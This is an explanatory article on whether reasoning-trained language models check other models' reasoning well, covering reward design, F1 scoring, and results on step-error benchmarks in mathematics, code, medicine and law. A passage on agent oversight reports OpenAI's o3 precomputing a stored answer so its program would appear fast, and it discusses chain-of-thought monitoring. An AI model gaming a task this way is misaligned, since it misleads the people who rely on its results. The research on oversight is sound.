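# Reasoning-trained models as overseers of other models' reasoning

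## What reasoning training is, and how an overseer is scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In recent years developers have trained many such models to write out long working before they answer, and these reasoning-trained models have become the usual choice for hard problems in mathematics and programming. People now also use them to check other models' work. A model in this role, called an overseer or judge, receives a problem together with another model's reasoning or answer and returns a verdict. Overseers are in demand because human experts take a long time to do the same work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that grading 200 model-written solutions to olympiad problems took more than 500 hours of expert labour.

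Reasoning training helps models solve problems. Whether it also helps them check solutions depends on what the training rewards and on what the tests of overseers measure.

### How a model learns to reason at length

A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes out on the way to its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such steps by prompting alone, without changing the model. When they placed eight worked examples before the question, a model with 540 billion parameters wrote out its own steps and reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

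Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does change the model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a pretrained model, gave it problems with known answers and sampled 16 attempts at each. A simple program scored every attempt, by comparing a mathematical answer with the reference or by running code against test cases. (A second reward, with the same weight, went to attempts that set out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.) Training then made the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. An attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives the weight

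*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so training on a successful attempt also reinforces any mistakes made along the way. The model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its chains grew longer and came to include checking and backtracking that the researchers had not explicitly taught. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including imitation of selected examples and rewards from models of human preference, so its behaviour does not come from the answer reward alone.

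Distillation is a cheaper way to get a similar result. A developer collects chains of thought from a reasoning-trained model and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. Guo and colleagues released several distilled models, which reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. A distilled model also counts as reasoning-trained, even if its own training didn't reward right answers.

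The usual reward depends only on the final answer, not the steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives the practical reason: for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right steps, but a program can check the final answer. Another reason is that a model under heavy training finds ways to exploit neural networks that score answers or steps, so Guo and colleagues kept them out of the reasoning reward.

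A right answer is weak evidence of right reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on the hardest olympiad-level set. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on answer rewards and found solutions in which the correct result appears with no valid derivation before it. An answer reward gives such solutions as much credit as a proof. They then allowed the model no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the test, and they suspect that memorisation accounts for much of this.

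The training also does not reliably produce chains that an outsider can check. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. Before and after training, they measured how far the model's answer changes when its chain is cut short, and whether a second model, reading the chain with the answer deleted, reaches the same conclusion with and without the question. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Some developers do reward the reasoning itself. *VeriLogic* (2026) scores separate lines of logical argument and their submitted proofs, but its checks do not cover every sentence.

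The usual reward, then, gives a model no credit for finding an error in another model's work, so any skill at that is a by-product. There is some reason to expect such skill, because reasoning-trained models often check their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. However, this self-checking happens while a model is still working on its own solution, and an overseer has to judge a finished one that it did not write.

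### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

In the most demanding task, the overseer reads a solution split into numbered steps and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. Test designers ask for the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as wrong. If one step computes *x* = 2 where *x* should be 3, the next may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

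A coarser job is to accept or reject a solution as a whole. Lu and colleagues count a solution as acceptable if its final answer is right, while Pandit and colleagues also require every step to be correct and properly justified. An overseer that accepts a lucky guess is therefore right only by the first standard. The main use of such an overseer is to sample solutions from a solver until the overseer accepts one. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. For example, a solver might be right half the time, and the overseer might accept 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the overseer would then accept 45 correct and 15 wrong, so 75% of the accepted solutions would be correct and the gain would be 25 percentage points.

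An overseer choosing between two answers only has to rank them, so it can do this well even when both are bad. The order in which the answers appear can affect its choice. When Guo and colleagues had a model compare pairs of answers to produce training data, they showed it each pair four times with the answers in random order, averaged the scores, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference.

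Flagging misconduct in an agent's reasoning is a different task. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by writing and running code, and it can break the rules and still deliver a correct result. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 computed an answer in advance and stored it so that its program would appear very fast. Checking only the output could miss this. The agent's chain of thought may reveal it, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable reasoning is useful only if a monitor can detect dangerous behaviour from it.

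Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. Pandit and colleagues tested the same judges on different tasks using the same 200 solutions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 out of 100 on accepting or rejecting whole solutions, second only to GPT-5. It scored 52.5 on naming the first error, behind four models that it had beaten on whole solutions. The wording of the request accounts for part of the drop. When the model labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it marked as wrong, its score rose to 62.8. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for tool-using agents, where the strongest judge labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in 65.8% of cases. Judges that were good at one task did tend to be good at the other (a correlation of 0.90).

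The gap can be much larger. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Is PRM Necessary?* that reasoning-trained models with high step-finding scores were unreliable at picking the correct solutions out of their own attempts. On difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct. This may be partly because correct solutions to difficult problems are rare. If the solver in the earlier example were right 2% of the time instead of half the time, the same overseer would accept about 2 correct solutions and 29 wrong ones in every 100, so only about 6% of the solutions it accepted would be correct.

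### Two kinds of error

An overseer makes a false acceptance when it passes flawed reasoning or a wrong answer, and raises a false alarm when it faults sound reasoning or a correct answer.

Papers use "false positive" for both false acceptances and false alarms, depending on which verdict counts as positive. Lu and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positives are false acceptances. Yang and colleagues treat "misbehaviour" as the positive verdict, so theirs are false alarms. Mang and colleagues use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning, which is a fault in the solution and doesn't involve an overseer. The following sections use "false acceptance" or "false alarm", whatever the original paper's wording.

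Step-finding allows another failure that neither term covers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that an overseer may rightly reject a flawed solution but blame the wrong step. Step-finding tests give no credit for that, so a low score on flawed solutions can come from misplaced blame as well as from false acceptances.

### The F1 score

Tests of step-finding usually report one number, the F1 score. Let *a* be the overseer's accuracy on flawed solutions, meaning the share in which it names the correct first error, and let *b* be its accuracy on sound solutions, meaning the share that it passes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

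F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

Feng and colleagues report accuracies of 71.1% and 83.8% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning-trained model, on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. The harmonic mean is twice their product (11,916) divided by their sum (154.9), or about 77. An ordinary average would be nearly the same because the two accuracies are close. The harmonic mean is useful when they are far apart, as the following cases show. The figures for the two smaller models come from Zheng and colleagues and are for the same problems.

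| Overseer | Flawed solutions (%) | Sound solutions (%) | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 77 |
| Imaginary overseer that passes everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0.9 | 98.3 | 49.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 |

An overseer that passes every solution has an F1 of zero. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passes almost everything, while Llama-3.1-8B passes fewer than 1% of sound solutions. Larger models can be just as lopsided. On the harder problems of Pandit and colleagues, the ordinary average of Llama-3.3-70B's two accuracies was 49.4 but its F1 was 2.5, so one accuracy must have been near 1% and the other near 98%.

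This F1 differs from the standard F1, which combines precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues call theirs "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion.

F1 also doesn't show how strict an overseer is. A lenient overseer that scores 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 72, and so does a harsh one with those figures reversed. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound from flawed reasoning, apart from overall strictness, and either can change without the other. Zhou and colleagues made a model stricter or more lenient without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations at the breaks between paragraphs of its verdict. When they applied the vector uniformly, it raised one accuracy and lowered the other. Reasoning training could likewise raise F1 partly by making an overly lenient model stricter, so it is worth reading the two accuracies separately when a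 paper reports both.

### Three meanings of "better because of reasoning"

A reasoning-trained overseer may score higher than an ordinary one because of how training changed its weights, because of the extra text it writes while judging, or because it is more capable in general. Most head-to-head comparisons don't separate these causes.

To isolate the effect of the trained weights, a researcher needs two models with the same or nearly the same base, only one of which has had reasoning training, and both must judge within the same length limit. Feng and colleagues followed a single 7-billion-parameter model through training on answer rewards and found that its step-finding improved along with its problem-solving. This is close to the right design, but such training also tends to lengthen a model's reasoning chains, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the improvement can't be attributed to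 the weights without controlling for length.

Thinking time is easier to isolate, since one model can judge the same solutions with a short and a long allowance of text. When Pandit and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-120B at labelling steps, it scored 61.5 on its low effort setting and 74.6 on its high one. But gpt-oss-120B was already reasoning-trained, and a model without that training might benefit much less from a long allowance. Testing both models in a matched pair at both lengths would show whether the benefit of time depends on the training.

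Testing whether general ability explains an overseer's performance requires overseers that differ in how well they solve problems but share the same kind of training and the same allowance of text. A complementary test compares a reasoning-trained model with an ordinary one of equal solving accuracy, so that any remaining gap in how well they judge must come from something else. Solving and checking are linked in mathematics. In Feng and colleagues' counts, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself and 69% when it could not, though some of that difference may arise because harder problems have subtler errors. The link is much weaker in *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a test built on visual puzzles, where the rank correlation between solving and finding the first error was only 0.32 across 23 models. Gemma 3-27B was among the three best at finding errors but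 near the bottom at solving. A researcher who matches overseers on ability therefore has to match them on the kind of problem they will judge, and even then overseers that solve equally well may differ in how well they check.

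## Finding the first wrong step

Early tests suggested that language models could not find errors in reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on chains of thought, 2,186 in all, that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. In one chain, PaLM 2 sorts four words but leaves "hypochlorite" off the list in its fourth step. People without special training could spot such mistakes and nearly always agreed on where they were. GPT-4, the best of the models tested, was right in 52.9% of cases. Models could usually fix a mistake once somebody told them where it was, so the difficulty lay in finding it.

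Writing out more reasoning did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, instead of answering only yes or no, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on the swapped objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction puzzles. In general, the more text a method called for, the more often models reported mistakes in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm.

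All five models predate the spread of reasoning training, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about finding errors in students' solutions, even when the model has a reference solution.

### Competition mathematics

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, gave strong evidence that reasoning-trained models are better at finding the first wrong step. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four collections: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level).

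Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first step that contained a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. They were given reference solutions because they were slow and hesitant without them. At least three annotators had to agree on the same step, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions for which five annotators could not produce such a majority. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators agreed in only 48% of cases. ProcessBench therefore tests overseers on errors that experts can eventually agree on, and its scores may overstate the ability of overseers that would do worse on disputed ones.

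In one example, the problem is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the rule cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*), which has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning-trained model from Alibaba, checked the rule by trying it on 30°. The two sides came out as negatives of each other, and the model correctly identified this step as the first error.

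The table gives F1 scores. QwQ and OpenAI's o1-mini are reasoning-trained, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are ordinary models, and the last two rows are process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

| Overseer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
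| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

Every overseer did worse on harder problems, but o1-mini lost 11 points between the easiest set and Omni-MATH, while GPT-4o lost 26 and Skywork's model lost 50. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of flawed solutions, against 45.2% for GPT-4o, and passed 91.7% of sound ones, against 65.6%, so greater strictness can't explain its lead.

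QwQ's lead over GPT-4o is less secure. Zheng and colleagues sampled eight verdicts from each open model and took the most common, but ran GPT-4o only once. When QwQ gave a single verdict, picking the most probable token at every point, its average fell to 49.1. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average by less than three points. This way of picking tokens may work badly for long chains of thought, so 49.1 could understate what QwQ can do in one attempt. Still, much of its advantage in the table depends on voting. o1-mini's scores come from one verdict per solution, so they don't depend on voting.

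The process reward models did badly partly because of how developers label their training data. A common method labels a step correct if it is likely to lead to the right final answer, but a wrong step can also lead to the right answer, most often on hard problems. The labels also depend on which model continues the solution. The Qwen process reward model in the table was trained on human labels and beat the best of the five existing models by 14 points.

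### Chains written by reasoning-trained models

The solutions in ProcessBench are short, averaging between five and nine steps, and none came from a reasoning-trained model. Chains of thought from reasoning-trained models can run to thousands of words, with false starts and changes of plan. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test built from such chains. Reasoning-trained overseers had no clear advantage on it.

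DeltaBench contains 1,236 chains by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. Labelling every step would have taken annotators too long, so GPT-4 first grouped the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. A typical chain has 16 sections. For each section, annotators with master's or doctoral degrees recorded:

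- whether it starts a new approach;
- whether it helps to reach the right answer;
- whether it contains an error and, if so, the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction;
- whether it reflects on earlier work, and whether that reflection is correct.

In DeltaBench, an overseer has to list all the wrong sections of a chain. Its precision is the share of listed sections that really are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong sections that it lists. The macro-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two for each chain, averaged over chains. It is not comparable with a ProcessBench score because the formulas differ and because He and colleagues selected chains that automatic checks had marked as probably wrong. Because of that selection, DeltaBench barely measures how often an overseer would condemn a chain with no errors.

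GPT-4-turbo, an ordinary model, was the best overseer, with a macro-F1 of 40.8%. It found 57% of the wrong sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were actually wrong. GPT-4o scored 30.9%, DeepSeek-R1 28.4%, o1-preview 27.0% and o1-mini 19.9%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that shares its base with R1, scored almost as high as R1, at 27.3%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 16.3%, while the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 26.7%.

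o1-mini was 26 points ahead of GPT-4o on ProcessBench and 11 points behind it on DeltaBench. DeltaBench's wider range of subjects doesn't explain the reversal, because o1-mini was also well behind on the mathematics chains alone (16.7% against 28.6%). Having to list every error probably doesn't explain it either, because when He and colleagues counted only whether an overseer had found the first error, DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.9%, GPT-4o 36.9% and GPT-4-turbo 57.0%.

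Some of the failures had little to do with mathematical skill. The distilled models tended to answer the original problem instead of judging someone else's attempt. o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often assumed that a chain was correct without examining it properly. GPT-4o never made the first mistake and seldom made the second. A little training on judging might correct the first, so the distilled models' scores may understate their ability to recognise an error. Unwarranted trust is more worrying in an overseer because it leads directly to accepting incorrect chains.

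The prompted models, both ordinary and reasoning-trained, also did noticeably worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which score one section at a time, were less affected by length, though their overall scores were mostly lower. Most overseers were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a bad choice of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors.

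All three models that wrote the chains did worse when judging their own than when judging the others'. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own chains. Part of this gap may come from how the chains were selected. Most of them had failed, so a model judging its own chain usually faced a problem it had got wrong, while it may have been able to solve many of the problems that another model got wrong.

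### Errors that the author repairs

One wrong step usually breaks a finished proof, but it may do no harm in a long chain of thought, where the model can correct it later. Suppose a model writes *x* = 2 in step 5, notices in step 12 that *x* should be 3, and redoes the calculation from there. An overseer that identifies step 5 as wrong has found a real mistake, but the final answer doesn't depend on it, so rejecting the answer for that reason would be a false alarm.

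To avoid this, the overseer has to work out which earlier claims the author still relies on at the end. It can't stop reading at the first fault, as it could with a finished proof, and it can't trust every announced correction. A model may replace a right value with a wrong one, or announce a check and then repeat the same mistake. He et al. judged that about 68% of the reflections in their chains did not lead towards the right answer. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" are therefore poor evidence that the author has fixed anything.

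Which errors an overseer should report depends on the purpose of the check. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know about the errors that were never corrected. A developer who wants to reward careful reasoning throughout may also care about the corrected ones. DeltaBench marks errors and reflections separately, but its scores do not distinguish corrected errors from uncorrected ones. An overseer could therefore lose points for sensibly leaving out a corrected error, and nobody has measured how much this contributes to the low scores.

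Uncorrected errors cause a different difficulty, because they may become visible only later. In a medical case, an early diagnostic mistake can make each following statement look reasonable until one contradicts the facts. An overseer that reads forward and stops at the first step it can't accept will then blame the wrong step. *AgentProcessBench* offers a similar explanation for why judges of tool-using agents label steps well but have more trouble locating the first error: an early mistake spreads, and its consequences are easier to recognise than the mistake itself.

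In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by having the overseer check whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and then whether that step supports what comes next. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, something nearby is probably wrong. The overseer then examines that stretch more closely and lists at most five candidates for the original error. It rewrites each candidate and chooses between them by testing whether the inconsistency disappears.

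With Llama-3.3-70B on an artificial arithmetic task, the method did not improve on one that only reads forward when the problems were smallest (98.4% against 99.4%). On the largest problems, where an error has more room to spread, it scored 56.5% against 46.6%. This is the pattern to expect if spreading errors caused the difficulty.

The gains on more natural material are harder to interpret because the overseers also rejected more sound solutions with the new method. On the grade-school problems of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 71.0% of first errors with the forward-only method and 76.8% with the new one, but the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 97.4% to 90.7%. F1 rose only slightly, from about 82 to 83. In the medical test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct located 17.8% of errors when it judged each chain in a single reading and 40.0% with the new method, while the share of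 sound chains it passed fell from 98.7% to 71.1%. F1 rose considerably, from about 30 to 51.

### Medicine, law, code and an unfamiliar language

Most step-finding tests use mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a step is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used expert-checked arguments about medicine, science, law, computer programs and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. It tested whether an overseer could tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning and, on most of the datasets, also identify the flaw. Another model, from the Claude family, judged whether the overseer's explanation matched the expert's.

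The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when overseers only had to say whether a sentence or solution was sound or flawed. They judged single sentences in the surgery, law and Lojban tests, and whole solutions in the others. Of the three models, o3-mini always reasons at length before answering, GPT-4o is an ordinary model that does not, and developers can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet either way.

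| Material | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 84.2 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 57.7 |
| Surgery | 91.2 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.7 | 75.1 | 70.4 | – |
| University mathematics and applied fields | 87.9 | 81.6 | 76.7 | – |
| Python programs | 97.2 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 98.4 |
| Law | 71.8 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| Lojban | 81.4 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 92.3 |

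o3-mini had its largest leads over GPT-4o on Python programs and medical exam questions, and fell behind it on law. Its lead in programming fits the usual training, which rewards code that passes its tests. The result in law suggests that the benefit doesn't carry over to every kind of argument, although one small model is thin evidence for a general rule. The law set is small too, with 40 arguments about 10 questions.

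o3-mini's strictness also varied by field. In science it rejected 95.8% of flawed solutions but passed only 55.5% of sound ones. In law it caught only 48.5% of flawed sentences but passed 92.4% of sound ones. Adjusting its strictness to suit science would probably make it worse at law.

The gap between reasoning-trained and ordinary models was often larger when the overseer had to identify the flaw than when it only had to judge whether a solution was sound. In science, GPT-4o was only five points behind o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but it correctly identified the first error in 41.0% of flawed solutions, compared with 61.8% for o3-mini. On the medical exam questions, GPT-4o did so in 30.2% and o3-mini in 66.2%.

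The low human score on those medical questions should be interpreted with care. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that an earlier GPT-4 model mostly got wrong, and treated the answers from a United States exam as correct. Many of the clinicians had trained in Britain, and individual clinicians agreed with the exam's answer on only 51% to 59% of questions. Some of these disagreements may reflect differences in medical practice or faults in the exam. The models may also have seen the exam questions in training.

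Experts clearly outperformed the models on Lojban, both in recognising flawed sentences and in explaining the flaws. This is probably because the models were trained on little Lojban, so they can't tell whether a claim about its grammar is true, however carefully they follow the argument. Checking the logic of a step is of limited use if the overseer doesn't know the facts the step relies on.

These results are for models from early 2025 and earlier. In the science and mathematics sets, GPT-4 planted the flaws on request, and people then reviewed and often revised them. Errors that models make naturally may be easier or harder to find.

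### Newer and harder tests

Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, uses natural errors by much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. More than three-quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so an overseer can't simply compare an answer with one it remembers. A sound deduction from an earlier mistake still counts as wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

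ProcessBench scores were a poor guide to performance on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7 when it named the first error directly and 75.7 when it labelled every step. When naming the error directly, o3 scored 57.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.4. Among ordinary models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best with 31.4, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.3.

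The reasoning-trained models were thus mostly well ahead again, though many of them were also newer and better at mathematics. Overseers ranked roughly by their ability to solve very hard problems. The weaker overseers failed by marking nearly every step as correct. Reasoning training did not fully prevent this. For example, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which reasons at length, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result after proving it for a single input.

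Voting helped QwQ a lot on ProcessBench but did almost nothing on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues took up to 16 quick verdicts on each step from the open model gpt-oss-20B and used the majority verdict. This was hardly better than using one quick verdict, and well short of what the same model achieved when it reasoned for longer.

How easily a mistake was caught also depended on which model made it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes most easily when they came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini had the most trouble with Gemini's mistakes. A test built from weak models' work can therefore make an overseer look more reliable than it would be when checking a strong model.

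Pandit and colleagues also found that, on nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, which is encouraging for oversight. However, the comparison favors the overseer, because a model that writes 60% of its steps correctly and then marks every step as correct will be right in 60% of its verdicts without checking anything. Only accuracy above that level reflects skill at finding errors.

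Tests from 2026 extend the task to agents, whose records mix reasoning with actions and their results. On *AgentProcessBench*, from March, the strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, located the first error in about two-thirds of cases. In *CodeTracer*, from April, the overseer has to identify the steps that contributed to a programming agent's failed run. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 46% and 48%. GPT-5 stopped searching earlier than the others and named fewer steps, which gave it the best precision, 45.0%, but it missed some steps that contributed to the failure. All three models needed roughly twice as many tokens to examine the longer records that harder tasks produced.

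## Training, thinking time or general ability: what causes the difference

Reasoning-trained overseers may owe their lead in mathematics and code to their training, to the extra text they write while judging, or to greater general ability. The usual case for crediting the training has three premises:

1. A reward for right answers favours a model that notices its own slips in time to correct them.
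2. Noticing a slip in one's own unfinished working takes the same skill as finding an error in a finished solution.
3. That skill does not depend on who wrote the solution, so it carries over to other authors' chains of thought.

### Catching one's own slips

A model can earn more reward without checking its work any better, for instance by making fewer slips or by settling more reliably on methods it already knew. Researchers disagree about which of these changes the training produces. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), one of several attempts to settle the matter, summarises the earlier findings. A trained model is more often right on a single attempt, but the base model it was trained from solves more problems when both get many attempts. Some studies conclude that training mainly strengthens habits the base model already had.

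Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested the first premise more directly. They trained two copies of each of their ordinary Qwen2.5 models, rewarding one for right answers and the other for correct verdicts on its own solutions. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite a 7-billion-parameter model's working on 1,545 problems into partial solutions with planted mistakes, and asked the models to continue them. The copy trained on answers recovered from the mistakes only slightly more often than the original model, while the copy trained on verdicts recovered much more often. This is evidence against the idea that answer rewards alone teach a model to catch errors, though planted mistakes may differ from a model's own. It also fits earlier reports, cited in the paper, that much of the visible checking in chains of thought has little effect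 on the final answer.

### From solving to checking

Feng and colleagues make the strongest case that training a model to solve problems also teaches it to check solutions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems, rewarding only final answers, and tracked its solving accuracy and F1 on ProcessBench. Both rose on all four problem sets, and F1 often rose first. On the grade-school and MATH problems, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, while solving accuracy improved more gradually. On OlympiadBench, F1 rose steadily while solving accuracy fluctuated.

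Feng and colleagues infer that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it masters the corresponding solutions. But the base model had no training in following instructions, so part of the early rise in F1 may come from learning how to carry out the judging task and report a verdict. The curves also show only F1, which could rise because the model's verdicts became less lopsided.

Chen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which makes the first explanation less of a concern. They used the same collection of training problems and the same 10,240-token limit as Feng and colleagues, but their results were mixed. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a solution was right, where the solutions came from another model, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1.

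| Starting model | Before training (%) | Trained on answers (%) | Trained on verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The largest model gained almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' run at the same size. Practice at solving barely helped the smallest model and made the middle one worse. Transfer from solving to judging may therefore require a large enough model, although three models are too few to establish that.

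The smallest model did not get better at judging its own solutions either. After it was trained on answers, Chen and colleagues used its verdicts to help choose among its answers, and accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.2 points compared with a majority vote. This counts against the second premise, at least for small models, because the same model wrote the solutions and only the task had changed.

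The third premise needs qualifying too, because stronger models' errors are harder to catch, as Pandit and colleagues also found. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic mistakes, while strong solvers more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. An overseer that is good at spotting contradictions and arithmetic mistakes may therefore miss the errors strong solvers tend to make.

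### Matched models

Feng and colleagues also compared three 32-billion-parameter models from the same family. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an ordinary model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracies on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench and their average F1 over all four parts.

| Overseer | GSM8K, flawed (%) | GSM8K, sound (%) | Omni-MATH, flawed (%) | Omni-MATH, sound (%) | Average F1 |
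|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 | 97.9 | 24.1 | 92.5 | 49.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 98.4 | 59.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.1 | 97.4 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

The gaps are much too large to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, the ordinary model averaged 45.1 instead of 49.3, which gives an idea of how much these scores vary with the set-up. The distilled model already had most of the gain, so a model can become a much better overseer without going through reinforcement learning itself.

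The gain came with more false alarms on the hardest problems, where the share of sound solutions that the overseer wrongly flagged rose from 7.5% to 16.2%. On grade-school problems, that share barely rose.

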